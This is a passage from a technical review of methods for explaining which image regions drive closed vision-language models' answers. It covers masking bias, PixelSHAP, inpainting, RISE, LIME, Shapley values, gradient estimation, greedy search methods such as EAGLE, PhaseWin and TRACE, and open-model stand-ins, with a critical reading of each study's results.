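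Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a clear example with a transformer. It correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias over many images, they compare how often the model gives each answer before and after random masking:

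bias = D_KL(answers to altered images ‖ answers to original images)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows the more they differ. The formula needs only the model's answers, so it works with text-only access. If a model answers "Yes" for half of a set of street photos, and for 30% of them after the user hides random regions, the bias is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.08. Some of that shift may be legitimate, because a random mask will sometimes cover a stop sign. With the brain scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

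Correcting the bias takes more access than measuring it. Researchers had already tried retraining models on masked images and redesigning them to ignore missing parts, but an outsider can do neither. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and adjust its output scores z to Wz + b, fitting W and b so that predictions for masked images match those for the originals as closely as possible. This simple correction often did as well as retraining or better, but it needs the output scores, which text-only interfaces don't return. An outsider can change the fill colour, but replacing black with the average colour gave inconsistent results. The most useful finding for users of closed models is that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is hidden. Keeping masks small and hiding about the same area in every altered copy should make the copies more comparable.

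Chaturvedi and colleagues give a rough idea of how large this problem can be for VLMs. In 1,611 images, they masked either regions marked as relevant to the question or regions elsewhere in the image. GPT-4o's answer changed in 74.7% of cases when they hid a relevant region and in 58.0% when they hid an irrelevant one. For Llama 3.2, an open model, the figures were 75.7% and 55.4%. So hiding an irrelevant region produced most of the apparent effect of hiding a relevant one.

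Strange-looking edits don't explain all of this. Chaturvedi and colleagues counted an answer as changed if its text similarity to the original fell below 0.90, so a different choice of words could count as a change, and some of the "irrelevant" regions may have contained useful context. A user can subtract the background effect whatever its cause. In the street photo, they would cover a patch of sky with a mask of the same size and colour as the one over the sign, and credit the sign only with the difference between the two effects. For GPT-4o in Chaturvedi and colleagues' experiment, that difference would be 16.7 percentage points.

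### PixelSHAP and the shape of the mask

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compared three mask shapes on both closed and open models. Its method, PixelSHAP, finds the objects in an image with Grounding DINO, outlines them with SAM, and sends the model copies of the image with different combinations of objects hidden. It then scores how similar each new answer is to the original answer and combines the scores into a Shapley value for each object, which the next section explains.

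An exact mask follows the object's outline and leaves the surroundings untouched, but the silhouette may reveal what the object is. A grey octagon on a pole, for example, is still recognisable as a stop sign. A plain box removes the silhouette but may cover parts of other objects, such as the head of a pedestrian standing in front of the sign. Goldshmidt's design starts with the plain box and then restores every other object the box overlaps, following that object's exact outline, so the pedestrian is visible again while the sign stays hidden.

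Goldshmidt tested the masks on images in which one object was the right answer. To create the test, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with boxes around the objects that people had labelled. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photo that required attention to one object, and named that object as the target. PixelSHAP succeeded if it ranked the target first.

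| Model | Overlap-avoiding boxes | Exact masks | Plain boxes | Best result minus central-object baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 57.6% | 53.2% | 23.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 30.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.8% | 49.3% | 43.9% | 12.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 15.3 points |

The baseline, which always picks the object nearest the centre of the photo without using the model, found the target in 37.5% of cases. Always picking the largest object found it in 22.7%. PixelSHAP improved on the central-object baseline by 23 to 30 points for the two commercial models and by about half as much for the two open models, although Goldshmidt states the 23 to 30 point gain for all models.

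Plain boxes changed the answers of all four models the most. For GPT-4o, hiding the top-ranked object lowered the similarity score by 30.3 with plain boxes, 27.6 with overlap-avoiding boxes and 24.8 with exact masks. But plain boxes were the worst of the three at finding GPT-4o's targets. They hide more of the picture, including parts of neighbouring objects, so a bigger change doesn't mean the user has found the right object. Tuning a masking method to produce the largest change will therefore favour masks that cover too much.

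The success rates measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because GPT-4o chose as the target the object that someone *should* look at to answer the question. Being scored on targets it chose itself doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o, since Gemini scored higher. Goldshmidt goes beyond plausibility and suggests that the commercial models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. Another possibility is that weaker models' answers vary more for unrelated reasons, which would make any map of them noisier.

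It is also unclear who chose the targets. Goldshmidt presented a second paper on PixelSHAP at a workshop in October 2025. A draft of it, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), gives the same COCO results for all four models, to the second decimal place, but states that human annotators picked the objects and wrote the questions. The two accounts can't both be right for the same results. The draft reports using 250 COCO images. With so few, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus six points, so the three-point advantage of overlap-avoiding boxes over exact masks on GPT-4o would mean little on its own. It is more persuasive that the same mask did best on all four models.

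The draft adds a test on 250 traffic scenes. Overlap-avoiding boxes again did best for GPT-4o, at 63.8% against 59.2% for exact masks and 55.7% for plain boxes, but for Llama exact masks were ahead by 0.3 points. To test PixelSHAP's dependence on the segmenter, Goldshmidt distorted the objects' outlines by 10–30%, and performance fell by 8–15%. This test doesn't cover objects that the detector misses entirely, which can never appear on the map. Performance also fell in scenes with more than 15 objects.

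The number of requests needed is also uncertain. For a scene with 10 to 15 objects, one part of the draft gives 100 to 300 requests, while another gives two to three per object, or 20 to 45 in total. Anyone planning to pay for them should run a small trial first.

### Removing objects with an image generator

The user can have an image generator replace an object with a plausible background, a technique called inpainting, instead of covering it. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added inpainting to three attribution methods that had relied on blur, noise or grey fill. All three became more accurate and less sensitive to their settings.

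Filling a hidden region with plausible content can still give misleading results. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, hid the centre of various images, had the image generator Stable Diffusion fill it in, and then had VLMs caption the filled-in images. In the captions, a man in a blue shirt became a woman in a blue shirt, and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail". The captions may have accurately described what the generator had painted. In the street example, a generator might replace the stop sign with a speed-limit sign, and the user would then measure the effect of changing the sign instead of the effect of having one.

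Even a successful removal may leave clues about the object in the rest of the image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* therefore includes a check that also works on closed models. It inpaints one object out of a photo and tests whether the model still detects that object. If so, the model is inferring the object from context, and the photo is unsuitable for measuring what the object itself contributes.

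*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) makes a large comparison of people and VLMs on this kind of edit, using a method called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. GPT-4o lists the objects in a scene, leaving out background such as sky and ground, and SAM 3 outlines them. The researchers merge nearby objects with the same label, so a group of candles counts as one object, and discard any object that covers more than 30% of the image. Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 then removes the remaining objects, one per copy of the image. Fourteen people checked whether each object was gone, and the researchers reviewed every flagged image and threw out the failures, leaving 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions.

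For each image, 19 VLMs, including closed models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a one-sentence guess at what was happening. The researchers also gave 227 people the same instruction and collected 16,603 usable descriptions, about ten per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene, so memory of the original could not affect a description of the edited copy. An object's importance is the average difference in meaning between descriptions of the image with the object and descriptions of the image without it.

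The models agreed with people about the most important object in 57–65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Each scene had three to six objects to choose from, so random guesses would agree about 25% of the time. The models' rate of agreement was therefore much closer to the human rate than to chance. *Scene Understanding Maps* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025), an earlier study with the same basic design, removed objects from 38 images and found a similar level of agreement, with the model's most important object matching people's in 73.5% of images (±7 points).

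Some of the disagreement between models and people comes from scenes where people also disagree with each other. In the quarter of scenes with the least human agreement, models matched people 34% of the time and people matched each other 29% of the time, a difference that could be chance. The figures were 51% for models and 65% for people in the next quarter, and 74% and 99% in the third. The 99% is partly a result of sorting the scenes by the same people's answers. Still, ambiguous scenes don't explain the whole gap between models and people.

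A model may actually give some kinds of objects more weight than people do, so none of these figures is an error rate for the maps.

### Whether the size bias comes from the edit

Wen and colleagues found that the models' descriptions depended more than people's on objects that were large, central or visually striking, and less on whether a person was present. Size seemed to matter most. Models with a stronger size bias tended to agree less with people (correlation −0.61), although this is a rough estimate from only 19 models. In one scene, people's descriptions depended most on a fishing rod, and all 19 models missed it. The researchers attribute this to a white bird that covered much more of the picture.

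The fishing rod shows another possible reason for a low score. Without it, people described rubbish instead of fishing equipment. Models could often still infer what was happening from the other objects, or they described the missing object as if it were there.

The size bias could also come from the edits. Removing a large object leaves the generator a large area to repaint, with more room for mistakes and invented details. If models react to those, large objects will seem more important than they are.

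Giving people the same edited images answers part of this objection. If the generator painted a bench where a bus had been, people would see the bench too and change their descriptions. Visible side effects should therefore raise the scores of large objects for both people and models, so they can't easily explain why models are *more* sensitive to size. But a model might detect faint traces of editing that people don't notice. The 14 checkers would not have ruled this out, because they were asked only whether the object was gone.

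Wen and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the editing caused the size bias. They recreated all 1,306 edits with MAT, an older generator that works differently and sometimes leaves visible flaws, and the size bias remained. They also measured how much Nano Banana 2 had changed the image outside the object it was removing. These stray changes were only weakly related to the object's size (a correlation of −0.17 between size and how well the rest of the image was preserved). They were also related to the importance scores about as strongly for people as for 18 of the 19 models. For the remaining model, GPT-5.4 nano, the relationship was weaker than for people, so stray changes can't explain its size bias either.

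The models may still be reacting to the repainted area itself, which is the same size whichever generator fills it. Repainting empty stretches of road, wall or grass in various sizes would test this directly. If a model's descriptions changed more as the repainted area grew, part of the size bias would come from the edit. The same control is useful to someone mapping a single photo, who usually won't have 227 people to describe the edited copies.

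## Turning changed answers into an importance map

To build an importance map, the user sends a closed VLM many altered copies of a photo and scores each answer by how closely it matches the answer to the original photo. The user then combines the scores into one number per region. A poor scoring method or combination rule can make an important region look irrelevant, however many requests the user sends.

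### Scoring an answer

Token probability is the most sensitive score, where the interface returns it. It can register a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 that would take hundreds of written answers to detect. But it depends on the exact wording. If the original answer was "The car has to stop" and hiding a patch of sky makes "The car must stop" more likely, the score falls although the model's judgement hasn't changed. In long answers, words that depend on grammar also obscure changes in the words that depend on the image. Chen and colleagues' method, EAGLE, adds up the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They therefore report separate results for "sensitive" tokens, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked.

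With text-only access, the user can send the same altered image r times and count the k answers that match the original. The score is k/r. It is easy to interpret, but the user must define what counts as a match, which is simple for "Yes" and harder for a paragraph. The score can also miss small changes near its ceiling of 1. If the model answers "Yes" every time with and without the stop sign, both scores are 1, even if removing the sign made "Yes" slightly less likely.

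Embedding similarity gives a graded score from a single written answer. An embedding model E turns a text into a vector, so that texts with related content get similar vectors, and the score is

cos(E(y), E(y′))

where y is the original answer and y′ the new one. PixelSHAP scores GPT-4o's answers this way. The trouble is that related content is not the same as agreement. "The car on the left has to stop" and "The car on the right has to stop" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so the score may barely fall. A change from one short sentence to a friendly paragraph with the same meaning may lower it much more, and the map will then highlight whatever made the model chatty.

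A judge model, a second language model that compares the two answers, will usually detect a change from "left" to "right". Its verdict depends on what the user asks it. "Yes, because of the sign" and "Yes, because of the pedestrian" count as the same if the question is whether both answers tell the car to stop, but as different if the question is whether they give the same explanation. Using a judge requires an extra request per answer. It also makes mistakes, so the user should check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The judge shouldn't have access to the photo, because its own interpretation of the scene could then affect the score.

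The map also depends on which answer is used for comparison. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compare the model's text with the correct answer instead of its original one. For simple classification, they have the model name a category in a fixed sentence, then count the steps between that category and the correct one in WordNet, a database that links word meanings. For open questions, they use embedding similarity. The choice makes little difference when the original answer was right, but when it was wrong, the map shows which regions affect how close the model gets to the correct answer, and these may not be the regions that led to its mistake.

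For a user who can see only the model's text output, the safest choice is usually to ask a question with few possible answers and repeat it enough times to count how often each answer occurs.

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest rule is to apply the earlier influence formula to each region in turn, taking the answer score f for the full photo and subtracting the score with that region hidden. For n regions, which may overlap, this takes n + 1 images before any repeats. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested a version in which a 64-pixel square moves across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 441 positions if the square stays inside the image.

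Now suppose the street photo contains two identical stop signs, A and B, and a background, C. The model answers "stop" in 90% of repeats when at least one sign is visible and in 10% when neither is. Hiding A alone leaves the rate at 90% because B is still visible. Hiding only B or only C also leaves it at 90%. All three regions score 0 and the map is blank, although the signs together raise the rate by 80 percentage points.

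More repeats can't fix this, because they would only make the user more certain of the three zeros. The missing information is in the images where both signs are hidden, so the remaining methods hide regions in combination.

### Random masks: RISE and LIME

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides random parts of the image and averages over the results. It starts from a 7×7 grid in which each cell has an even chance of staying visible, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Masking pixels independently would allow far more combinations than anyone could sample, and small scattered changes can make a model's output jump. After N masks, the importance of pixel λ is

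S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

M_i(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, I ⊙ M_i is the masked image, and E[M] is the average visibility, which is 0.5 here. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the masks' soft edges, the formula gives the average score of all the masked images in which the pixel is visible.

In the two-sign photo, images with A or B visible always score 0.9, so each sign gets 0.9. Of the images with C visible, three quarters also show at least one sign, so C gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. RISE therefore ranks the signs above the background, but the background's value still looks substantial because only the differences between regions are meaningful. A user who wants the background at zero can subtract from each region's value the average score of the images in which that region is hidden, which gives 0.4 for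 A and B and 0 for C.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another. Some of their maps still had visible background noise, partly because they used only a sample of the possible masks. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of each word given the words before it as the score, so "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption got separate maps. This method would work on a closed VLM only if it returned probabilities for supplied text.

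Random masks use requests efficiently because every answer provides information about every region. Suppose a user has 400 requests for 20 regions. Hiding one region at a time allows about 20 repeats for each, and at a rate of 90% the margin of error on a region's score is about ±19 points. With 400 different random masks and one answer to each, every region is visible in about 200 images and hidden in about 200. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is at most about ±10 points. However, hiding half of every image makes distribution shift worse, and a VLM may reply that it can't see enough to answer.

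LIME uses the same kind of data but fits a weighted sum to it. If m_i is 1 when region i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ_m π(m) · [f(m) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i m_i]²

The factor π(m) makes copies closer to the original photo count for more. The weight w_i is region i's importance. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples per image in their comparison.

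If all eight combinations of A, B and C count equally, the fit gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, with w_0 = 0.3. These scores are reasonable, but the linear model describes the VLM poorly. It predicts a "stop" rate of 70% with one sign visible and 110% with two, because a sum can't represent that either sign is enough. The result also depends on π. If π puts nearly all the weight on copies with at most one region hidden, which all score 0.9, the three fitted weights drop to nearly 0 and LIME fails in the same way as hiding one region at a time.

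### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are regions and the winnings are the answer score. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i among n regions is

φ_i = Σ_{S not containing i} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i. The second is the rise in the score when i joins the regions already visible. The formula therefore averages how much the score rises when i appears, over every possible order of revealing the regions one by one.

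Three regions can be revealed in six orders. In three of them, A is revealed before B and raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other three, B has already raised the score, so A adds nothing. A's average contribution is therefore 0.4. B also gets 0.4 by the same reasoning, and C gets 0 because revealing the background never changes the score. The values always add up to the difference between the scores for the full image and the fully hidden one, which is 0.8 here.

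A value of 0.4 is still easy to misread. Hiding A alone doesn't change the rate, while hiding it after B lowers the rate by 80 points. Hiding either sign never lowers the rate by 40 points. A model in which each sign adds 40 points, whether or not the other is visible, would have the same Shapley values. The user needs the scores of the individual combinations to tell the two models apart, so those scores are worth saving.

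The eight combinations take 80 requests at ten repeats each. With 20 regions there are 1,048,576 combinations, or more than ten million requests, so in practice users have to sample. One way is to draw random orders of the regions. Each order needs 19 new images, since the full image and the fully hidden image are always the same, so 50 orders would need about 950. Goldshmidt starts PixelSHAP by hiding each object on its own, citing a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values in earlier work on text prompts, and then adds random combinations. In the two-sign photo, the first step would return three zeros, so the importance scores would depend entirely on the added combinations.

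In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the requests by training a small neural network to imitate the VLM. They divide the image into 12×12 patches, mask 1,000 random sets of them, and record the probability the VLM assigns to its original answer each time. They then train a two-layer network to predict that probability from which patches were visible. The network only has to imitate the VLM for one image and one question. It runs almost instantly, so they can estimate Shapley values from as many combinations of patches as they like without querying the VLM again.

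On yes-or-no questions about objects, the patch that this method ranked first for LLaVA-1.5 was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest of the three patches that people had chosen, compared with 3.6 for a tool based on the model's own attention weights. This is evidence that the method is plausible. To test whether it is also faithful, Zhu and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance. In a photo of a traffic light, removing the top 10% lowered the answer's probability by about 0.6, while removing the bottom 80% hardly changed it.

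The values describe the small network rather than the vision-language model, though, and 1,000 examples are not many for learning how 144 patches interact. This may have affected one of the reported results. When the researchers asked about objects that weren't in the picture, the maps highlighted patches scattered across the whole image. They attribute this to the model examining the whole image before answering "no", which is possible. But if no single patch has much effect on a "no", the map will consist mainly of estimation errors, which would also be scattered.

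### How many repeats a map needs

The two-sign example used exact rates, but a user with text-only access sees only counts. If the true rate is p in two conditions and the user repeats each r times, the observed difference will stay within

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p) / r)

about 95% of the time. At p = 0.9 and ten repeats this comes to 0.26. So two conditions must differ by about 26 points before the difference stands out from chance. A region that lowers the rate from 90% to 70% would go unnoticed more often than not.

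Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a normal distribution and ten answers are too few for that assumption to hold. Fisher's exact test, which works directly with the counts, doesn't find a significant difference between 9 out of 10 and 4 out of 10, though it does if the second count drops to 3.

Small effects take many requests to detect. An observed difference of 5 points reaches the threshold at about 277 repeats of each condition, but if the true effect is exactly 5 points, the observed difference will fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 565 repeats of each condition. A map of 20 regions would then take nearly 12,000 requests, and it would still miss the two signs if the user hid one region at a time.

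Other ways to reduce the noise take fewer requests. Every comparison uses the unaltered photo, so repeating that photo 200 times instead of ten lowers the threshold from 26 points to about 19 without any extra repeats of the altered copies. Shapley values also cancel some of the noise by averaging over several combinations. In the two-sign example, 80 requests give each value a margin of error of about ±0.14, small enough to separate 0.4 from 0. When there are too many combinations to test them all, asking once about many is better than asking ten times about a few, because each new combination reduces the error from both the randomness in the answers and the choice of combinations.

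Even at the 95% confidence level, about five of every 100 irrelevant regions will appear to matter. Repeating the whole experiment and keeping only the regions that appear to matter both times removes most of these false positives.

### Estimating gradients from noise

Instead of hiding regions, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the gradient, the quantity that many methods for open models begin with. They add faint random noise z to every pixel of the image x, record the answer score, and repeat. The estimate is

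ĝ = (1 / (nσ²)) Σ_i f(x + z_i) · z_i

where n is the number of noisy copies and σ the strength of the noise. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the score, high scores will tend to come with positive noise at that pixel, and the average will be positive there. This is called the likelihood-ratio method. With enough copies and faint enough noise, the estimate approaches the true gradient.

An accurate estimate requires a great many noisy copies of the image. A small colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with its own gradient to estimate, and each request returns only one score. Zhang and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates on image classifiers whose true gradients they could compute. With 10,000 noisy copies, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients was 0.114, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With 100,000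 copies, it was 0.205.

Adding noise only inside a small random block helped. The similarity rose from 0.148 with blocks half the size of the image to 0.385 with blocks a tenth of its size. However, the proof that blocks reduce the error assumes that each pixel receives noise equally often, which requires more copies in total when the blocks are small.

Despite this, maps made from the estimates did slightly better than maps made from true gradients on two common tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and averages the answer's probability as they are removed, so lower is better. The insertion test reveals pixels in the same order, so higher is better. For a vision transformer, the best gradient method scored 15.1 on deletion and 70.0 on insertion with true gradients, and 14.3 and 72.5 with estimated ones. Zhang and colleagues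 suggest that the noise smooths the gradient and so brings out more robust features. If so, a good test score does not show that the estimate is close to the true gradient.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-Vision, an early OpenAI model that could read images. In one example, the model had to say which of two cars was slower and wrongly chose the left one. The map put nearly all the importance on the left car. The researchers took this to mean that the model had hardly attended to the right car and couldn't judge speed from a picture.

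The map doesn't support that reading, because it measures how the answer responds to faint noise, and a region can matter a great deal even if faint noise there doesn't change the answer. In the two-sign photo, faint noise on either sign would leave the rate at 90%, so both gradients would be zero. Similarly, GPT-Vision may have based its wrong answer on a detailed comparison of the two cars and still given the same answer when faint noise was added to the right car.

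The answer score is a further weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the embedding similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, so the score had to distinguish "left" from "right", a difference that embeddings can barely capture. It may have depended more on the model's phrasing than on which car it chose. If the score hardly changed, the map would still show random patches of apparent importance, because with a constant f the formula only averages random noise, which doesn't cancel everywhere.

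The user could test directly whether GPT-Vision ignored the car on the right by making a large change to it, such as removing it or replacing it with one that is obviously parked, and counting how often the model still answers "left". Mirroring the photo would show whether the model tends to answer "left" regardless of what is there. If neither removing nor replacing the car changed the answers, that would be real support for the claim that the model ignored it.

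### Searching for the regions that matter most

EAGLE looks for a small set of regions that accounts for the answer, and ranks all the regions along the way. Chen and colleagues divide the image into a set V of 64 superpixels and score any subset S by the two measures described earlier, sufficiency and necessity, summed over the answer's tokens:

sufficiency(S) = Σ_t p(y_t | S, Q, y_1 … y_{t−1})

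necessity(S) = Σ_t [1 − p(y_t | V without S, Q, y_1 … y_{t−1})]

Here Q is the question and y_t is the token at position t of the original answer. EAGLE is designed to maximize F(S), the sum of the two terms.

64 regions have too many subsets to test them all, so EAGLE searches greedily. It tries each region alone and keeps the best one, then tries adding each of the other 63, and so on until it has ranked them all. That makes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets to test. Each set S needs one image that shows only S and one that hides only S, so the search needs about 4,160 images. A region's brightness on the map depends on how much F rose when the search added it.

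The two-sign photo shows why EAGLE needs both sums. If the search used sufficiency alone, the first sign it picked would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second would add nothing, so one of two identical signs would look irrelevant. If it used necessity alone, no region would raise the score at the first step, and the search would have no basis for choosing. With the two combined, A and B each raise F by 0.8, in either order, and C raises it by 0. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they explained captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model. Sufficiency alone gave an insertion score of 0.698 and a deletion score of 0.525, necessity alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, and the combination gave 0.701 and 0.460, at least as good as the better of the two on both tests.

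EAGLE also did better than two gradient-based methods on every open model Chen and colleagues tried, from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. For the same captions, the best insertion score among the gradient methods was 0.561. Some of EAGLE's advantage is built in, because its search maximises nearly the same quantities that the two tests measure. The gains were much smaller on whole answers to MMVP questions, where EAGLE scored 0.796 against 0.776 when applied to LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues say this is because those answers depend more on reasoning and knowledge of language.

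EAGLE's study of errors is more convincing, because it is based on what the model writes. When a model wrongly says that an object is present, EAGLE searches for the regions that affect the correct answer, "No", and then removes regions until the written answer changes. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, and recognised it once EAGLE removed the head of the fork.

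The search is slow, taking 436 seconds per caption on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for the gradient methods. Using fewer, larger regions would save much of that time. With 36 regions, the search needs 666 steps, a third as many, and the insertion score fell only from 0.701 to 0.687.

The table lists each combining rule's scores for the two-sign photo and the number of different images the rule would need for a photo with 20 regions.

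| Method | Scores for A, B and C | Images for 20 regions |
|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 21 |
| RISE | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 4,000–8,000 in the original tests |
| LIME, equal weighting | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 1,000 in a typical run |
| Shapley values, exact | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley values, 50 random orders | About 0.4, 0.4, 0 | About 950 |
| Greedy search, sufficiency and necessity | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | About 420 |

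Greedy search needs many requests with text-only access, because the user would have to replace EAGLE's probabilities with the share of matching answers across repeated requests. At ten repeats, a map with 64 regions would take about 41,600 requests.

Noise also harms a greedy search more than an average. At each step the search keeps the candidate with the highest score, which may be highest only by chance. Suppose 64 candidate regions each preserve the original answer half the time. After ten repeats of each, the best will usually score 80% or 90%. The search will add that region to its set, mark it as the most important, and build every later step on it.

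### Reaching the same ranking with fewer requests

Most of the work in a greedy search is re-scoring weak regions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by working in phases. Each phase scores all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It then shortlists the regions that did nearly as well, drops the clearly useless ones, and leaves the rest for the next phase. The search re-scores only the top of the shortlist until the gains become small compared with the first one. If the number of phases doesn't grow with the number of regions, doubling the regions doubles the amount of scoring, rather than quadrupling it as in ordinary greedy search.

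For CLIP ViT-L/14, an image classifier based on a vision transformer, PhaseWin needed 872 evaluations per image instead of 1,736, and the insertion score fell from 0.824 to 0.799. RISE scored 0.636 with 5,000 evaluations. PhaseWin's score fell more for a CLIP model with an older convolutional design, from 0.653 to 0.598, so the loss from using fewer evaluations isn't always small.

The same paper removes a common justification for greedy search. A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score if the score never falls as regions are added and is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Gu and colleagues show that the sum of sufficiency and necessity can't be submodular except in a trivial case. For a one-token answer, F(S) and F(V without S) always add up to 2, so moving a region into S raises F(S) by exactly as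 much as it lowers F(V without S). As S grows, the set of remaining regions shrinks, so submodularity would require that the region's contribution neither rise nor fall. Each region would then add a fixed amount whatever else is visible, and there would be no need to search through combinations. Greedy search may still work well, as the results suggest, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

A greedy search can also miss regions that matter only together. If the model needs both the word "STOP" and the octagon around it, neither may raise the score alone, and the search may begin with something else. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that searches for a whole set of k regions at once. It draws random sets of that size, scores them, and keeps the best. It then makes the regions in those sets more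 likely to appear in the next round. After several rounds, the user can take the best set as the explanation or start a full ranking from it.

Starting PhaseWin from TRACE's set reduces the number of evaluations only slightly. On yes-or-no questions about objects, an ordinary greedy search of Qwen2.5-VL 3B took about 4,150 evaluations per map and PhaseWin took 2,240. Starting from TRACE's set lowered this to 2,100, with an insertion score of 0.930 against 0.925. For LLaVA-1.5, the number fell from 1,540 to 1,430. TRACE also requires users to choose k in advance, and because it samples at random, two runs can return different sets.

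The single set is more useful for finding what would correct an error. Applying one TRACE mask changed the wrong answer to the right one in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-1.5. However, TRACE searched a huge number of possible masks for ones that led to the correct answer. Some of the masks it found may work only because the masked picture is unusual input for the model. Testing masks of the same size elsewhere in the image would help to show whether this is happening.

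PhaseWin and TRACE still need a probability for the target answer. The roughly 2,100 evaluations for a PhaseWin map of GPT-6 Luna would cost about 20 cents through OpenAI's Decisions API, assuming 1,000 tokens per photo.

Far fewer methods are available for models that return only text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, describe attribution in this setting as largely unexplored, even for written prompts. They collect a model's responses to many prompts and train a second model to score how well each sentence of a response fits each sentence of its prompt. They then use those scores to train a small network that estimates which sentences of a new prompt influenced a given sentence of the response. Once trained, the network needs no further requests to the closed model, so the work shifts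 from each explanation to the training. The method handles sentences, not images, and its explanations come from a different model that has only learned to imitate the closed one.

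## Using an open model as a stand-in

A user who can't see inside a closed model can run an open one on the same photo. The user gives the open model the image, the question and the closed model's answer, then measures how strongly each region supports that answer. The open model doesn't have to write the answer itself. Because its weights are public, the user can compute how probable it considers any text, with or without a region R hidden. If S is the stand-in and a is the closed model's answer, the score for R is

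influence_S(R) = log P_S(a | I, Q) − log P_S(a | I with R hidden, Q)

This avoids several problems of text-only access. The wording of the answer stays fixed, the user doesn't have to average repeated runs to reduce randomness in the scores, and scoring a thousand altered copies takes only computing time. The user can also read the open model's gradients or attention weights for the same answer.

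*ViRA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about very large photos, maps attention by averaging the attention from the final reply to each part of the image, then dividing by the attention that part receives when the model writes a general description. The division removes image tokens that attract attention whatever the request. The study includes these maps for five open models but not for the proprietary ones, because their attention weights are unavailable. An open stand-in would fill that gap only with a map of its own attention.

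### Borrowed models and trained imitators

The simplest stand-in is an existing open model, used unchanged. This assumes that two separately trained models rely on the same regions for the same answer. *AttriBoT* (2024), a set of techniques for speeding up attribution in text, gives some support for this assumption when the models are closely related. It found that a small model's scores for a larger model's answer were highly correlated with the larger model's own scores. But its argument for using small models depends on the two models sharing an architecture, training data and a training objective. Someone explaining an answer from GPT-6 Astra can't count on finding an open model that similar.

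The alternative is to train a model to imitate the closed one on a collection of its inputs and outputs. This assumes that an imitator that gives the same answers will also respond the same way when part of the input is removed. It may not learn this from ordinary photos. If stop signs and brake lights nearly always appear together in the training photos, the imitator can match every answer by relying on either. Training on altered photos would separate the two, as Zhu and colleagues did with 1,000 masked copies of a single image, but the closed model then has to answer questions about every copy.

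### Agreeing on answers but not on evidence

Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as two models making similar predictions for the same input while giving its features different importance. In the street case, the closed model might answer "Yes" because of the brake lights and the open model because of the stop sign. The open model's map would then be plausible but unfaithful to the closed model.

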